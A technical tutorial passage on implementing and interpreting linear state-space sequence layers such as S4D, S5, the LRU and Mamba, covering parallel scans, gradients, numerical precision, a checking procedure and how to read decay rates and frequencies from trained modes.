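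These figures overstate the computation needed for dense layers whose A never changes. In such a layer, all segments of equal length share the same power of A, so a specialised program could use repeated squaring to compute A², A⁴, A⁸ and so on just once each. Each combination would then take N² multiplications, or 4,096 for N = 64. The same shortcut reduces the number for modes to N complex multiplications, so diagonalisation still has a large advantage.

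General-purpose scans don't use the shortcut. Each step carries its own λ, so the eigenvalues can change from step to step, as they do in selective layers or when S5 handles irregular gaps between measurements. A fixed convolution kernel can't handle eigenvalues that change between steps.

Diagonalisation also splits the computation into N separate scans, one per mode, over pairs of single complex numbers. Bizzi and colleagues run their scans this way. Someone studying a trained layer can therefore compute the full history of one mode from the layer's input without computing the others.

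### Gradients as a scan run backwards

Training requires the derivative of the loss, the measure of the network's error, with respect to every state. A change in x_k affects the loss in two ways. It changes the output at step k directly, and it changes x_{k+1} by λ times as much. Write e_k for the direct effect and g_k for the total. Then

g_k = λ g_{k+1} + e_k,

starting from g_L = e_L at the end of the sequence. This is the original recurrence with time reversed and e in place of the input, so the same scan computes it. A program can reverse the order of the data, run the scan and reverse the result, or reverse the indices inside the scan, which Särkkä and García-Fernández say is often more efficient.

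In the four-step example, suppose the loss is the sum of the four states. Every e_k is then 1, and the recurrence gives g₄ = 1, g₃ = 1.5, g₂ = 1.75 and g₁ = 1.875. The value of g₁ is correct because the input at step 1 contributes 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875 to the sum.

The remaining derivatives need no further recurrence. The derivative with respect to the term added at step k is g_k. For λ, which acts at every step, it is the sum of all the products g_k x_{k−1}:

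1.75 · 1 + 1.5 · 2.5 + 1 · 4.25 = 9.75

These products are independent, so the processors can compute them all at once and add them in a tree. The program needs the states from the forward pass, so it must either store them or recompute them. If A is dense, its transpose replaces λ in the backward recurrence. If λ is complex, some software uses its conjugate, depending on how the software defines a complex gradient.

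### Partial results are not states

A scan produces many numbers that the layer never holds as a state, such as the 5.5 in the example. That number summarises steps 3 and 4, and is the state the mode would have reached if the sequence had begun at step 3. The mode's actual state after step 4 is 6.125.

These partial results depend on the algorithm. The Hillis–Steele scan also produces a 4, for steps 2 and 3, which never appears in Blelloch's scan, and a plain loop produces neither 4 nor 5.5. All three programs run the same layer and give the same output, and a programmer can change the number of rounds without changing the network. It would therefore be a mistake to read the partial results as steps in the network's reasoning, or ten rounds of a scan as ten stages of thought.

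The partial results contain no extra information about the sequence, because they can be recovered from the states. For example, 5.5 = x₄ − λ²x₂ = 6.125 − 0.25 · 2.5. An analysis of a trained layer should use the final states and check which step each one belongs to, because reading the output of Blelloch's down-sweep without applying the shift would assign every state to the wrong input.

### From 2017 to S5

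Martin and Cundy wrote a parallel scan for GPUs in 2017 and compared it with a program that went through the steps one by one but handled all the features in parallel. The table gives the speed of the scan relative to that program, for a single sequence:

| Features | 16 steps | 256 steps | 4,096 steps | 65,536 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 1.02 | 38.5 |
| 32 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 2.94 | 41.8 |
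| 128 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 3.36 | 17.5 |

The scan was much slower on short sequences, which Martin and Cundy attribute to repeated passes over the data and communication between processors. Even the best speedup was far below the factor of several hundred that was theoretically possible, by their formula, on the largest GPUs of the time.

The gains were smaller in complete networks, because the recurrence is only part of the computation. At 65,536 steps, training became 9.2 times faster for the Simple Recurrent Unit, a light gated layer, but only 1.4 times faster for Martin and Cundy's own variant of the LSTM, the standard gated recurrent network. At 256 steps or fewer, the scan slowed down every network they tested. They kept the total number of steps in each batch constant, so batches of short sequences contained hundreds or thousands of sequences, which gives a GPU enough parallel work without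 a scan.

They also trained their LSTM variant to remember the sign of the first input until the end of the sequence. It learned this 6 to 10 times faster than an optimised standard LSTM on sequences of 1,024 and 8,192 steps. On sequences of about a million steps, it took 9.7 hours on average, while the standard LSTM had not converged after several days. The scan probably accounts for only part of the speedup, since it sped up the same variant so little in the other test. Removing the nonlinear dependence between steps also lets a GPU process the inputs for all steps in one large matrix multiplication.

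Martin and Cundy used only diagonal matrices because multiplying full N×N matrices takes on the order of N³ operations. They expected to lose little by this, arguing that a fixed full matrix only scales and rotates the state, and that "the same rotation at every element seems unlikely to be useful". Fixed rotations did turn out to be useful, since the later layers S4D, S5 and the LRU all rely on modes that rotate by the same angle at every step.

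S4 and S4D didn't use a scan during training. They have a separate system for every channel, so a layer with 512 channels and 64 modes per channel would have 32,768 modes to scan. Smith and colleagues judged a convolution to be much more efficient in that case. S5's single shared system made the scan practical. For image classification, it had 512 channels but a state size of only 384. Smith and colleagues proved that S5's running time and memory are of the same order as S4's as long as the state size grows no faster than the number of channels. On the pendulum task with irregular measurements, S5 took 0.25 seconds for each pass through the training data. The Continuous Recurrent Unit, an earlier model built for such data, took 22 seconds when Smith and colleagues ran it themselves.

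*Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix-Scannable Models* (2025) shows that a parallel scan can also compute many later sequence models, each with its own associative operator. These models train in parallel over the sequence but generate one step at a time. A scan can't speed up generation because each new input depends on the previous output, but the layer only needs to keep its latest state and update it once per step, which takes little compute.

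## Choosing and checking an implementation

A program can run a set of modes with a scan, by stepping through the sequence in a loop, by convolving the input with the layer's kernel, or by cutting the sequence into chunks and processing each chunk with matrix multiplication. In exact arithmetic, all four methods give the same output, but they differ in speed, memory use and the layers they can handle.

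### Four ways to run the same modes

The table is for one channel with N modes, L steps and chunks of ℓ steps. It leaves out constant factors except where they matter.

| Method | Arithmetic | Memory | Requires | Wins when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | NL | The current state, N numbers | Nothing | Generating step by step, or training on many sequences at once |
| Parallel scan | About 3NL | All states, NL numbers, in a standard version | A linear recurrence | Sequences are long and few |
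| Convolution | NL for the kernel, then L log L per sequence | A few times L | A time-invariant layer | Each channel has many modes |
| Chunks | (ℓ + 2N)L | States at chunk boundaries, NL/ℓ numbers | Many columns of data that share eigenvalues | The chip has fast matrix units |

The memory column doesn't include states stored for computing gradients.

Generation uses the loop, and the layer keeps only its latest state, which leaves memory for larger batches. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) found that their model generated 4 to 5 times as many tokens per second as a Transformer of similar size.

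For convolution, the program pads the input and the kernel with zeros to at least 2L − 1 steps, applies a fast Fourier transform (FFT) to both, multiplies the two transforms and transforms the product back. All sequences in a batch share one kernel, so the program computes it only once. Mamba and Griffin have no fixed kernel, so they can't use this method. Convolution gives the outputs but not the states, so a model that reads a prompt this way has to compute the final state separately before it can start generating.

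Gu and Dao point out that the loop can need fewer operations than convolution when the sequence is long and the state size N is moderate. The number of operations per step grows with N for the loop and with log L for convolution, where L is the sequence length, but the loop has the smaller constant factor.

Chunking uses the same division into segments that Martin and Cundy used for their scan, with a matrix multiplication replacing the loop inside each segment. Take λ = 0.5 and inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 again, in chunks of two. The matrix for a chunk is

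[[1, 0], [0.5, 1]].

It turns (1, 2) into (1, 2.5) and (3, 4) into (3, 5.5). The first chunk ends in state 2.5, so adding 0.5 · 2.5 and 0.25 · 2.5 to the two values in the second chunk gives the correct states, 4.25 and 6.125.

This takes more arithmetic than a loop when ℓ is large, but the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which modern chips do very fast. De and colleagues, who used Google's TPU-v3 for Griffin, list the chip's speed as 123 trillion operations per second for matrix multiplication and 3.8 trillion for elementwise operations, a ratio of 32. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* explains that scans can't use the matrix units. *Transformers are SSMs* (2024), which introduced Mamba-2, found its chunked algorithm 2 to 8 times as fast as Mamba's scan.

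The gain depends on multiplying each matrix by many columns of data at once. Mamba-2 allows this by using the same λ for many features. A time-invariant layer can reuse its matrix for every chunk of every sequence. The original Mamba has a different λ for every coordinate and every step, so each of its matrices would be multiplied by only one column.

### Why fewer rounds can take more time

A loop is sometimes faster than a parallel scan, even though the loop needs 1,023 rounds and the scan needs only 10 or 20. The reason is usually the time spent moving data. A chip has a small, fast memory next to its arithmetic units and a large, slower main memory, and updating a mode takes very little arithmetic for each number moved between them.

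De and colleagues calculate that one update of Griffin's recurrent layer reads three 2-byte numbers, writes one and performs six operations, which is 0.75 operations per byte moved. The elementwise units of a TPU-v3 can perform 4.2 operations in the time it takes to move one byte, so they are busy at most 18% of the time. Shortening the chain of arithmetic therefore doesn't help if the program still moves as much data.

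De and colleagues wrote a loop that keeps the state in fast memory and moves the other data in large blocks. With 8 sequences and 1,024 features, it ran almost three times as fast as the standard loop in JAX, Google's numerical library. By their count, keeping the state in fast memory removes only a quarter of the memory traffic, so the larger blocks probably contribute more to the speedup. The associative scan was significantly slower than the standard loop. In a full language model built on this layer, the custom loop cut the time per training step by 10–20%, while the scan increased it by up to 50%.

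De and colleagues suspect that the scan's tree of merges reads memory in an order that suits the TPU badly. The scan reduces only the number of rounds, although they write that it reduces the number of operations. This test already had 8,192 independent recurrences to run in parallel, so the scan's extra parallelism could help little. They warn that the result may not hold on other chips.

Mamba's scan avoids the memory problem. Its state has N numbers for each number in the input. For 8 sequences of 2,048 steps with 2,048 channels and N = 16, the input takes 134 MB in 32-bit numbers and the states take 2.1 GB. A standard program would write the eigenvalues and input terms, each also 2.1 GB, to main memory, read them back for the scan, write the states, and read the states again to compute the output.

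Gu and Dao fused these stages into one GPU program. It loads the layer's parameters and inputs into fast memory, discretises, scans, applies C, and writes only the outputs to main memory. This cuts memory traffic by a factor of about N. With N = 16, the fused scan was 20 to 40 times as fast as a standard scan in PyTorch. During training, the program discards the states and recomputes them for the gradients, which is faster than storing and reloading them.

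Without a scan, it takes many independent recurrences to keep a GPU busy. *Parallel Cascaded Recursive Filtering on Multi-Core CPUs and GPUs* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many for audio-style filters. Hiding memory delays takes about 31,000 threads on a GTX 1070 and 43,000 on an RTX 3060, but the filters usually have at most eight sections that could run in parallel, so the GPU version must also split the sequence into segments. Each segment computes almost all of its output before its starting state is available, then adds that state's contribution. The CPU version needs far fewer threads and doesn't split the sequence. By the same reasoning, an LRU with 384 modes processing 64 sequences has 24,576 independent recurrences, so a loop might already use such a GPU fairly well.

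### Timings from 2025 and 2026

Published speedups depend heavily on the loop used for comparison. Wu and Zolnikov (2026), in *ScanWeaver*, describe a compiler that turns recurrences into Blelloch scans for GPUs. At 1,024 steps, they measured:

| Program | Time |
|---|---|
| Generated scan | 0.032 ms |
| Loop inside one GPU program | 0.469 ms |
| Loop written in PyTorch | 51.7 ms |

The scan is about 1,600 times as fast as the PyTorch loop, but only 15 times as fast as a loop in a single GPU program. Most of the larger figure therefore comes from avoiding PyTorch's overhead at every step. (Wu and Zolnikov list Mamba's own program as stepping through the sequence in order, whereas Gu and Dao describe it as a parallel scan.)

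The amount of other work on the chip matters just as much. *Non-Commutative Lie-Algebraic State-Space Models* (2026) timed scans of matrices that represent rigid motions in three dimensions, in 64-bit arithmetic on an RTX 4080. With a light load and 2,048 steps, Blelloch's scan computed the states 37 times as fast as the loop. With 16 times the load, it was only 3 times as fast. At that heavier load, a full training step of the layer took 294 ms with Blelloch's scan and 312 ms with the loop. Blelloch's scan was 2.84 times as fast as Hillis–Steele, so the Hillis–Steele version must have taken about 835 ms, by far the slowest of the three even though it has the fewest rounds. Merging these full matrices takes more computation than merging modes, so a scan of modes should lose less of its advantage as the load grows.

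The best method on CPUs varies by manufacturer. *Vectorizing Recurrences over Semirings* (2026) reports that an associative scan tends to work best on Apple's chips, while adding up the paths from each input to each output tends to work best on AMD's Zen chips.

Some fast implementations change what the layer computes. In *Sliding Window Recurrences for Sequence Models*, Secrieru, Brixi and colleagues (2025) process chunks of 16 steps with matrix multiplication and pass information only from each chunk to the one after it. Their language models with about a billion parameters trained 10–40% faster than optimised Transformers and predicted text equally well. But an input stops affecting the layer's output after at most 31 steps, when an exact computation would still retain 73% of it in a mode with λ = 0.99. The approach works in their models because attention layers handle longer distances,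 but it would be a poor way to run a trained S4D or LRU.

Speed is rarely the main concern when studying a trained layer. A plain loop in 64-bit arithmetic can quickly compute a few hundred modes over a few thousand steps, and it gives every state with no further processing. A scan is worth the extra effort for training or very large datasets.

### Slow modes in low precision

Language models often use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with the range of a 32-bit number but only about two to three significant decimal digits. The largest bfloat16 number below 1 is 0.99609, as Secrieru and colleagues list. A program that stores a real λ directly in this format can't represent a decaying mode with a half-life above 177 steps:

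| Format | Largest value below 1 | Half-life in steps |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0.99609 | 177 |
| float16 | 0.99951 | 1,419 |
| float32 | 0.99999994 | 11.6 million |

The next two shorter half-lives available in bfloat16 are 88 and 59 steps, so a mode with λ = 0.99 and a half-life of 69 steps ends up with 59. Values of λ above about 0.998 round to 1, so a mode with λ = 0.999 never fades. In an LRU that recomputes γ = √(1 − |λ|²) from the rounded value, γ becomes zero and the mode disappears from the output.

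Rounding can make a rotating mode unstable, because its real and imaginary parts round separately. For example, a mode with |λ| = 0.999 and a period of 40 steps has its λ rounded to 0.98828 + 0.15625i in bfloat16, which has a magnitude of 1.0006. After 1,000 steps, the rounded mode has grown to about 175% of its starting size, when it should have shrunk to 37%.

Storing the decay rate instead of λ avoids this problem. Rounding a rate of 0.001 to bfloat16 changes it by at most 0.4%, which shifts a half-life of 693 steps by less than three steps. The program must then compute λ in float32 and keep it in float32. De and colleagues do something similar in Griffin, whose code computes the logarithm of each eigenvalue and then exponentiates it.

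The state needs float32 too. Suppose λ is exactly 0.99 and the input is always 1, so the state should climb to 100. With the state stored in bfloat16, it stops at 75, because the next step would add only 0.25 and bfloat16 numbers between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart, so the increase is rounded away. Secrieru and colleagues avoid this kind of loss inside a chunk by multiplying 16-bit numbers but summing the products in float32.

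### Running products and logarithms

There is a tempting way to compute a recurrence with ordinary cumulative sums. Write P_k for the product of the eigenvalues up to step k. Then

x_k = P_k (b_1/P_1 + b_2/P_2 + ... + b_k/P_k),

where b_i is the term added at step i. Most numerical libraries have fast cumulative sums and products, so this takes one line of code.

Dividing by the cumulative product P_k fails on long sequences because 1/P_k grows as fast as the mode decays. The largest float32 number is about 2^128, so a constant λ causes an overflow after 128 half-lives, which is about 840 steps for λ = 0.9 and 128 steps for λ = 0.5. The fastest-decaying modes overflow first, even though their states are of ordinary size. The associative scan avoids this overflow because it never divides. Its products also shrink to zero, but this is harmless because the earlier states they multiply contribute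 a negligible amount by then.

Heinsen (2023), in *Efficient Parallelization of a Ubiquitous Sequential Computation*, keeps the formula but works with logarithms:

log x_k = S_k + log(Σ exp(log b_i − S_i)),

where S_k is the running sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues and the initial state is zero. Taken literally, this overflows at the same point as before, since exp(−S_i) is 1/P_i. Heinsen's code uses a library function that subtracts the largest exponent before exponentiating, which prevents the overflow. On an Nvidia GPU, its advantage over a loop grew in proportion to L/log L.

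The logarithm of a negative eigenvalue or input term is complex, even though the final states are real. Some models are designed to avoid this. *Scalable Memristive-Friendly Reservoir Computing for Time Series Classification* (2026) uses a recurrence whose coefficients are always positive. The model in Faria and Candido Junior's *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (2026) passes everything it writes to memory through a function with only positive values. That function comes from the simplified gated networks that Feng, Tung and colleagues proposed in *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024).

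A trained S4D or LRU doesn't offer that choice. Its modes need complex logarithms, whose imaginary parts are running sums of angles. If a mode turns by one radian per step, the sum reaches 100,000 radians after 100,000 steps, and a single float32 rounding can then introduce an error of 0.004 radians. An associative scan is simpler for these models.

Chunked methods have the same problem on a smaller scale, because their matrices contain products of eigenvalues between pairs of steps. Secrieru and colleagues explain that dividing one running product by another can give 0/0 in 16-bit formats, and that subtracting running sums of logarithms loses precision when the sums are large and nearly equal. They instead multiply the eigenvalues between each pair of steps directly. This was robust for chunks of 16 steps when they compared the results and gradients in bfloat16 with a float64 reference.

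### A checking procedure

These errors rarely cause a crash. A network can learn to compensate for a faulty layer and still score reasonably well, even though the layer's half-lives differ from those the formulas give. It's therefore worth testing the layer by itself before interpreting its modes.

1. **Compare with a float64 loop.** Write the recurrence as plainly as possible, with 64-bit real and imaginary parts, and run both programs on random inputs. Divide the largest difference by the largest value in the reference, because dividing element by element gives huge errors wherever an output crosses zero. Run the fast program in float64 first, then in the precision it will actually use. The scans in *Non-Commutative Lie-Algebraic State-Space Models* stayed within about 10⁻¹³ of the expected values over 2,048 steps in float64. In float32, rounding errors persist for roughly 1/(1 − |λ|) steps,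 so a relative error near 10⁻⁴ is possible at |λ| = 0.999, though it should usually be much smaller.

2. **Test slow modes one at a time.** In a sum over hundreds of modes, one wrong half-life is easy to miss. Set all mode weights but one to zero, feed in a single 1, and measure the half-life and period from the output. Repeat this for |λ| = 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999, with sequences longer than the half-life.

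3. **Vary the length.** Try 1, 2 and 3 steps, a power of two, the numbers on either side of it, and several times the chunk size. The truncated layer of Secrieru and colleagues is exact for its first 32 steps, so a shorter test would find nothing wrong with it. Also put a single 1 at the last step and check that all earlier outputs are zero.

4. **Compare gradients.** Use the same loss for both programs and compare the derivatives for the decay rates, angles, input weights, readout weights and inputs separately. The derivatives for the angles of slow modes can be thousands of times larger than the others, so scale each group by its own size.

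All modes should be stable in these tests. If a mode grows, rounding errors grow with it, and two correct programs can produce very different outputs. Wu and Zolnikov ran into this problem and kept such runs separate from their correctness tests.

The pattern of a mismatch usually points to its cause:

| Mismatch | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Every output is off by the same factor, often 2 | The two programs treat conjugate pairs differently |
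| Each mode is off by its own constant factor | A missing γ or discretisation factor |
| An input at the first step never fades | The scan merges steps in the wrong order |
| Every state is one step late | A missing shift after Blelloch's down-sweep |
| Results are correct only up to the end of a chunk | The state doesn't carry over correctly |
| Only some lengths fail | Wrong padding |
| A late input changes earlier outputs | The FFT has too little padding, so the convolution wraps around |
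| Float64 agrees, but slow modes fail in lower precision | Rounding of λ or of the state |
| Infinite or undefined values, in fast modes first | Division by running products |
| Outputs agree, but gradients don't | An error in a hand-written backward pass, often a missing conjugate or an offset of one step |

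## Reading decay rates and frequencies from a trained layer

Once an implementation has passed these checks, you can calculate the modes of a trained S4D, S5 or LRU layer with arithmetic alone, because its parameters define them directly.

1. Compute every λ_n in 64-bit arithmetic with the formula in the layer's own code. For S4D, use the trained Δ.
2. Fold each angle into the range from 0 to π, since any other angle has an equivalent there. If this replaces λ_n by its conjugate, replace the weight by its conjugate too.
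3. Convert λ_n to a half-life and a period in steps. If the data have a sampling rate, divide both by the number of samples per second to get seconds.
4. Multiply c_n, b_n and the input factor (γ_n in the LRU) to get the mode weight. Double it if the code doubles the real part.
5. Add up the weights of modes that share an eigenvalue. If the layer stores both members of each conjugate pair, this leaves one mode per pair. For angles of 0 and π, keep only the real part of the weight.
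6. Rebuild the kernel from the resulting list, compare it with the layer's response to a single 1, and plot each mode's frequency response.

For example, the S4D-Lin mode with a = −0.5 + 4πi has a half-life of 139 steps and a period of 50 steps at Δ = 0.01. At 100 samples per second, these are 1.39 seconds and 0.5 seconds, and the mode's frequency is 2 Hz. With b = 1, c = 0.6 + 0.8i and an input factor of about 0.01, the weight has a size of about 0.02 after doubling.

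The imaginary part of a, 4π radians per unit of time, also corresponds to 2 Hz, but only because Δ equals the actual time between samples.

When the time gaps between inputs are irregular, S5 multiplies each gap by the mode's learned timescale, as Soydan and colleagues explain. The mode's half-life in seconds is then ln 2 divided by the product of that timescale and the continuous decay rate. This conversion doesn't work for Mamba, because its step size depends on the input. Soydan and colleagues trained an S5 layer and a Mamba-like layer on simulated detectors that glow and fade after a flash. At time gaps outside the training range, the S5 layer's effective decay rates stayed constant, while the Mamba-like layer's drifted.

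### The frequency response of one mode

A frequency response gives the factor by which a layer scales a steady wave of each frequency. Feed the wave exp(iψk) into a mode with eigenvalue λ = r exp(iθ) and weight w, where k is the step and ψ the wave's frequency. After a long time, the output is the same wave multiplied by

H(ψ) = Σ w λ^l exp(−iψl), summed over l = 0, 1, 2, ...

Each term is the previous one times r exp(i(θ − ψ)), so this is a geometric series:

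H(ψ) = w / (1 − r exp(i(θ − ψ)))

Solozabal and colleagues analyse S4D with this formula. The size of the response is

|H(ψ)| = |w| / √((1 − r)² + 4r sin²((ψ − θ)/2)).

The sine term is zero at ψ = θ, so the response peaks at the mode's own frequency, with height |w|/(1 − r). The squared response falls to half its maximum where the two terms under the root are equal. For slowly decaying modes, this happens when ψ differs from θ by about the decay rate, −ln r, so the peak is about two decay rates wide. Doubling the half-life makes the peak half as wide and twice as high.

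The layer outputs only the real part, which halves this peak and adds a mirror image at −θ. In the S4D example, the peak at 2 Hz is about 2.0 high, and the squared response falls to half its maximum at 1.92 and 2.08 Hz. The layer reduces a 3 Hz wave to less than a fifth of its original amplitude.

The two peaks can also interfere, shifting the maximum. For a mode with λ = 0.9 exp(iπ/8) and a weight of 1, the maximum is at 0.40 radians per step instead of 0.39. When a mode's frequency is well below its decay rate, the peaks usually merge into one at zero frequency. A mode with a half-life of 7 steps and a period of 565 would have no visible peak at its own frequency, so calling it an oscillator would be misleading.

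The response also takes time to build up, reaching half its full height after one half-life. If a mode's half-life is longer than the sequences, its response never reaches the peak that the formula gives.

### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Calling a mode interpretable can mean that its half-life and period describe how the recurrence behaves. That they do so follows from algebra, even before training, so this claim needs no experiment.

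It can also mean that the numbers match something in the data, such as footsteps at 2 Hz. Showing this requires comparing them with the data and with the layer's initial values, since the match may have been there before training.

The hardest claim to support is that removing the mode changes the network's behaviour as predicted. A mode can match a rhythm in the data even if the later layers don't use it.

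Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical Parameters*, found a similar gap in nine models pretrained to forecast time series. They trained linear readouts to recover properties such as trend slope and oscillation frequency from the models' hidden states. In 42 of 63 combinations of model and property, the readout achieved more than 95% of the correlation of a reference method with extra information. They then changed one property of the input series and measured how much of the appropriate change appeared in the forecast. On a scale where 1 matches the reference forecast, the median was 0.46, and three models' forecasts moved in the wrong direction when the trend slope changed.

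These results concern whole hidden states, but single modes could show the same gap. Yang and colleagues also point out that when intervening on a model changes its forecast, this shows only that the intervention has some influence. A good prediction about removing a mode should therefore specify the direction, size and timing of the effect.

### What the layer's behaviour fixes

Suppose two layers, each with one input and one output, have the same kernel. If the eigenvalues within each layer are distinct and no weight is zero, the layers must have the same eigenvalues with the same weights, counting both members of each conjugate pair. With N modes in each layer, the difference between the kernels is a weighted sum of powers of at most 2N different eigenvalues, and it is zero at every step. A Vandermonde matrix with distinct eigenvalues is invertible, so the equations for the first 2N steps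 have only one solution, in which every weight in this sum is zero. Since every mode has a nonzero weight in its own layer, the other layer must have a mode with the same eigenvalue and weight to cancel it.

Gaspard de Prony published a way to calculate the modes in 1795, which Pereyra and Scherer (2009), in *Exponential Data Fitting*, describe. Take the kernel 0.9^l − 0.8^l, whose first four values are 0, 0.1, 0.17 and 0.217. A sum of two modes always satisfies a rule of the form

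K_{l+2} = p K_{l+1} + q K_l.

The four values give 0.17 = 0.1p and 0.217 = 0.17p + 0.1q, so p = 1.7 and q = −0.72. The eigenvalues are the solutions of z² = 1.7z − 0.72, which are 0.9 and 0.8. Solving w₁ + w₂ = 0 and 0.9w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 0.1 gives the weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. If the number of modes is unknown, the method in *Exponential Decomposition and Hankel Matrix* first determines it as the rank of the sequence.

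The kernel doesn't determine the order of the modes, so mode 7 in one training run has no connection with mode 7 in another, and anyone comparing runs has to match modes by eigenvalue. It also doesn't determine how a mode's weight is divided between c_n and b_n. A mode with zero weight could have any eigenvalue without changing the kernel, and two modes with the same eigenvalue act as a single mode.

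With many inputs and outputs, as in S5 and the LRU, b_n becomes a row with one entry per input and c_n a column with one entry per output. The mode weight is then a matrix, the product c_n b_n. For example, with b = (1, 2) and c = (3, 0, 1), it is

[[3, 6], [0, 0], [1, 2]].

Every row is a multiple of (1, 2), so the mode takes in the second input twice as strongly as the first. We can still multiply b_n by any nonzero complex number and divide c_n by the same number, but the ratios between the entries of b_n are fixed, as are those between the entries of c_n. The middle row is zero, so the mode affects only the first and third outputs.

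When two modes have the same eigenvalue λ, their shared half-life and period are still meaningful, but their individual input and output ratios aren't. The two modes can have a combined weight matrix that no single mode could produce, and that matrix can be split into two modes in infinitely many ways.

### Lanczos's example

Modes that are unique in theory may be almost impossible to determine in practice. A classic example comes from Cornelius Lanczos's *Applied Analysis* (1956), and the US standards institute now uses it to test curve-fitting software, in NIST's *Lanczos1* and related datasets. It is the function

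f(x) = 0.0951 exp(−x) + 0.8607 exp(−3x) + 1.5576 exp(−5x)

at 24 points from x = 0 to x = 1.15. A sum of only two exponentials comes very close to it:

g(x) = 0.305 exp(−1.58x) + 2.202 exp(−4.45x)

If each point is one step of a recurrence, the values are:

| Step | x | Three modes | Two modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.513 | 2.507 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 2.044 | 2.045 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 1.366 | 1.370 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.927 | 0.929 |
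| 10 | 0.50 | 0.378 | 0.376 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.088 | 0.089 |
| 23 | 1.15 | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The largest difference is 0.0064, at step 0, even though the three modes have half-lives of 13.9, 4.6 and 2.8 steps and the two modes have half-lives of 8.8 and 3.1 steps.

Even with the right number of exponentials, the fit needs very precise data. The true value of the first weight is 0.0951. When f is given to six digits, the best fit has a first weight of 0.0963, according to the certified values Stata lists. With five digits, as in NIST's *Lanczos3*, it is 0.0868, about 9% too low.

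Errors can also change what kind of mode appears. In the Prony calculation above, rounding 0.217 to 0.22 gives eigenvalues of 1.03 and 0.67, so one mode seems to grow. Truncating 0.217 to 0.21 gives a rotating pair with a period of 21 steps.

More data helps, but noise can still produce false oscillations. *A modified Prony algorithm for exponential function fitting* (Osborne and Smyth, 1995) simulated a constant plus two plain decays. With 32 points and noise of about 3% of the curve's height, six of ten fits contained a decaying oscillation, and those six fitted the data better than any sum of plain decays could. When the noise was 30 times smaller, none of the fits contained one. Some modes may also be harder to determine than others, so *Separation-free exponential fitting with structured noise* (2025) defines a separate condition number for each exponent and each weight.

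A trained layer's own half-lives can be computed exactly from its parameters, but what they reveal about the task is uncertain. Training adjusts the layer only through its effect on the loss, which would be almost the same for f and g, so two training runs could end with different half-lives and behave alike.

Having several channels may reduce this problem. In *Stabilization of parameter estimates from multiexponential decay through extension into higher dimensions*, Bi, Fishbein and colleagues (2022) studied magnetic resonance signals made up of two decays. Two of their example signals nearly coincide, although the shorter time constant is 20 in one and 40 in the other. Their estimates became much more stable when they measured the same decays under a range of settings that changed the two amplitudes differently. By the same reasoning, half-lives should be easier to estimate reliably in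 a layer with many inputs and outputs than in a single-channel layer, provided that the weights of similar modes vary differently across the input-output pairs.

### Well-separated oscillations

Bi and colleagues contrast the Fourier transform with fitting decays. The Fourier transform splits a signal into pure waves and has a condition number of one, so it doesn't amplify errors. Fitting slowly fading modes with well-separated frequencies is almost as well conditioned.

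We can measure how similar two modes are by treating their kernels, before taking the real part, as long vectors and finding the cosine of the angle between them. Another geometric series gives its size:

overlap = √((1 − |λ₁|²)(1 − |λ₂|²)) / |1 − λ₁λ̄₂|

An overlap of 1 means the kernels are proportional, and 0 means they are perpendicular. Lanczos's two faster decays have an overlap of 0.97. Two modes with half-lives of 139 steps and periods of 8 and 16 steps have an overlap of 0.03. If these two modes are added with equal weights, a single mode can reproduce only about half of the result's energy (the sum of its squared values). In Lanczos's example, the two-mode version misses less than a hundred-thousandth of the energy.

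For modes with equal decay rates, the overlap depends on the ratio of their frequency gap to that rate. A gap of ten times the decay rate gives an overlap of about 0.2. At initialization, neighbouring modes in S4D-Lin have an overlap of 0.3. In S4D-Inv with N = 64 and Δ = 0.001, the initial overlap is 0.001 between the two fastest modes but 0.83 between the two slowest, so the slowest frequencies are the hardest to determine.

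The modes of an LRU can be even more crowded. With 384 modes on a ring with radii from 0.9 to 0.999, neighbouring angles are about 0.008 radians apart after folding, while the median decay rate is about 0.05. Many modes therefore have close neighbours, so their decay rates and frequencies are hard to interpret individually.

### Reading four modes

Suppose a layer with one input and one output was trained on sequences of 1,000 steps, at 100 samples per second, and has these modes:

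| Mode | Half-life | Period | Weight | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 139 steps (1.39 s) | 50 steps (0.5 s) | 0.1 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 steps (0.1 s) | None | 2.0 | 30 |
| 3 | 11 steps (0.11 s) | None | −1.9 | 31 |
| 4 | 20,000 steps (200 s) | None | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

The gain is the size of the mode's contribution to the output after the layer receives 1,000 steps of an input of size 1 oscillating at the mode's own frequency. For modes that don't rotate, the input is constant.

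Mode 1 amplifies a steady 2 Hz wave about tenfold and keeps ringing for more than a second after the wave stops. No other mode has a similar frequency, so the kernel determines these numbers well. But S4D-Lin with Δ = 0.01 has this mode before any training, so the row is not evidence that the layer learned a 2 Hz rhythm from the data, or that the network depends on one.

Mode 2 has the largest weight, and its part of the state halves every tenth of a second. Mode 3 cancels most of mode 2's contribution to the output, so mode 2 does not dominate the output.

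The same is true of mode 3, which has the largest gain. The overlap between the two modes is 0.999. Their combined kernel starts at 0.1 and stays within 0.04 of zero from step 4 onwards. Their combined response to a constant input is about −1.2, compared with 30 and −31 for the individual modes. Together they give the layer a weak, short-lived response, so the table is not evidence of two separate memories of 0.10 and 0.11 seconds.

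Mode 4's state fades very slowly, but a constant input of 1 changes the output through this mode by only 0.001 over a whole sequence, so the mode is no evidence that the layer uses information from the distant past. Training could hardly have determined its half-life either, because the mode loses only about 3% of its size over 1,000 steps, and a half-life of 200,000 steps would have given almost the same output. A small weight can still matter in a mode this slow: with a weight of 0.001, a hundredth of mode 1's, mode 4 would change the output by about 1.

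## Whether learned modes match patterns in the data

Showing that a trained mode reflects a rhythm in the data requires comparing it with both the data and the mode's value at initialization. Most published studies make only one of these comparisons, and few look at single modes. They usually examine whole kernels, which are sums of many modes, or the distribution of a layer's eigenvalues.

### Image kernels and the length of a row

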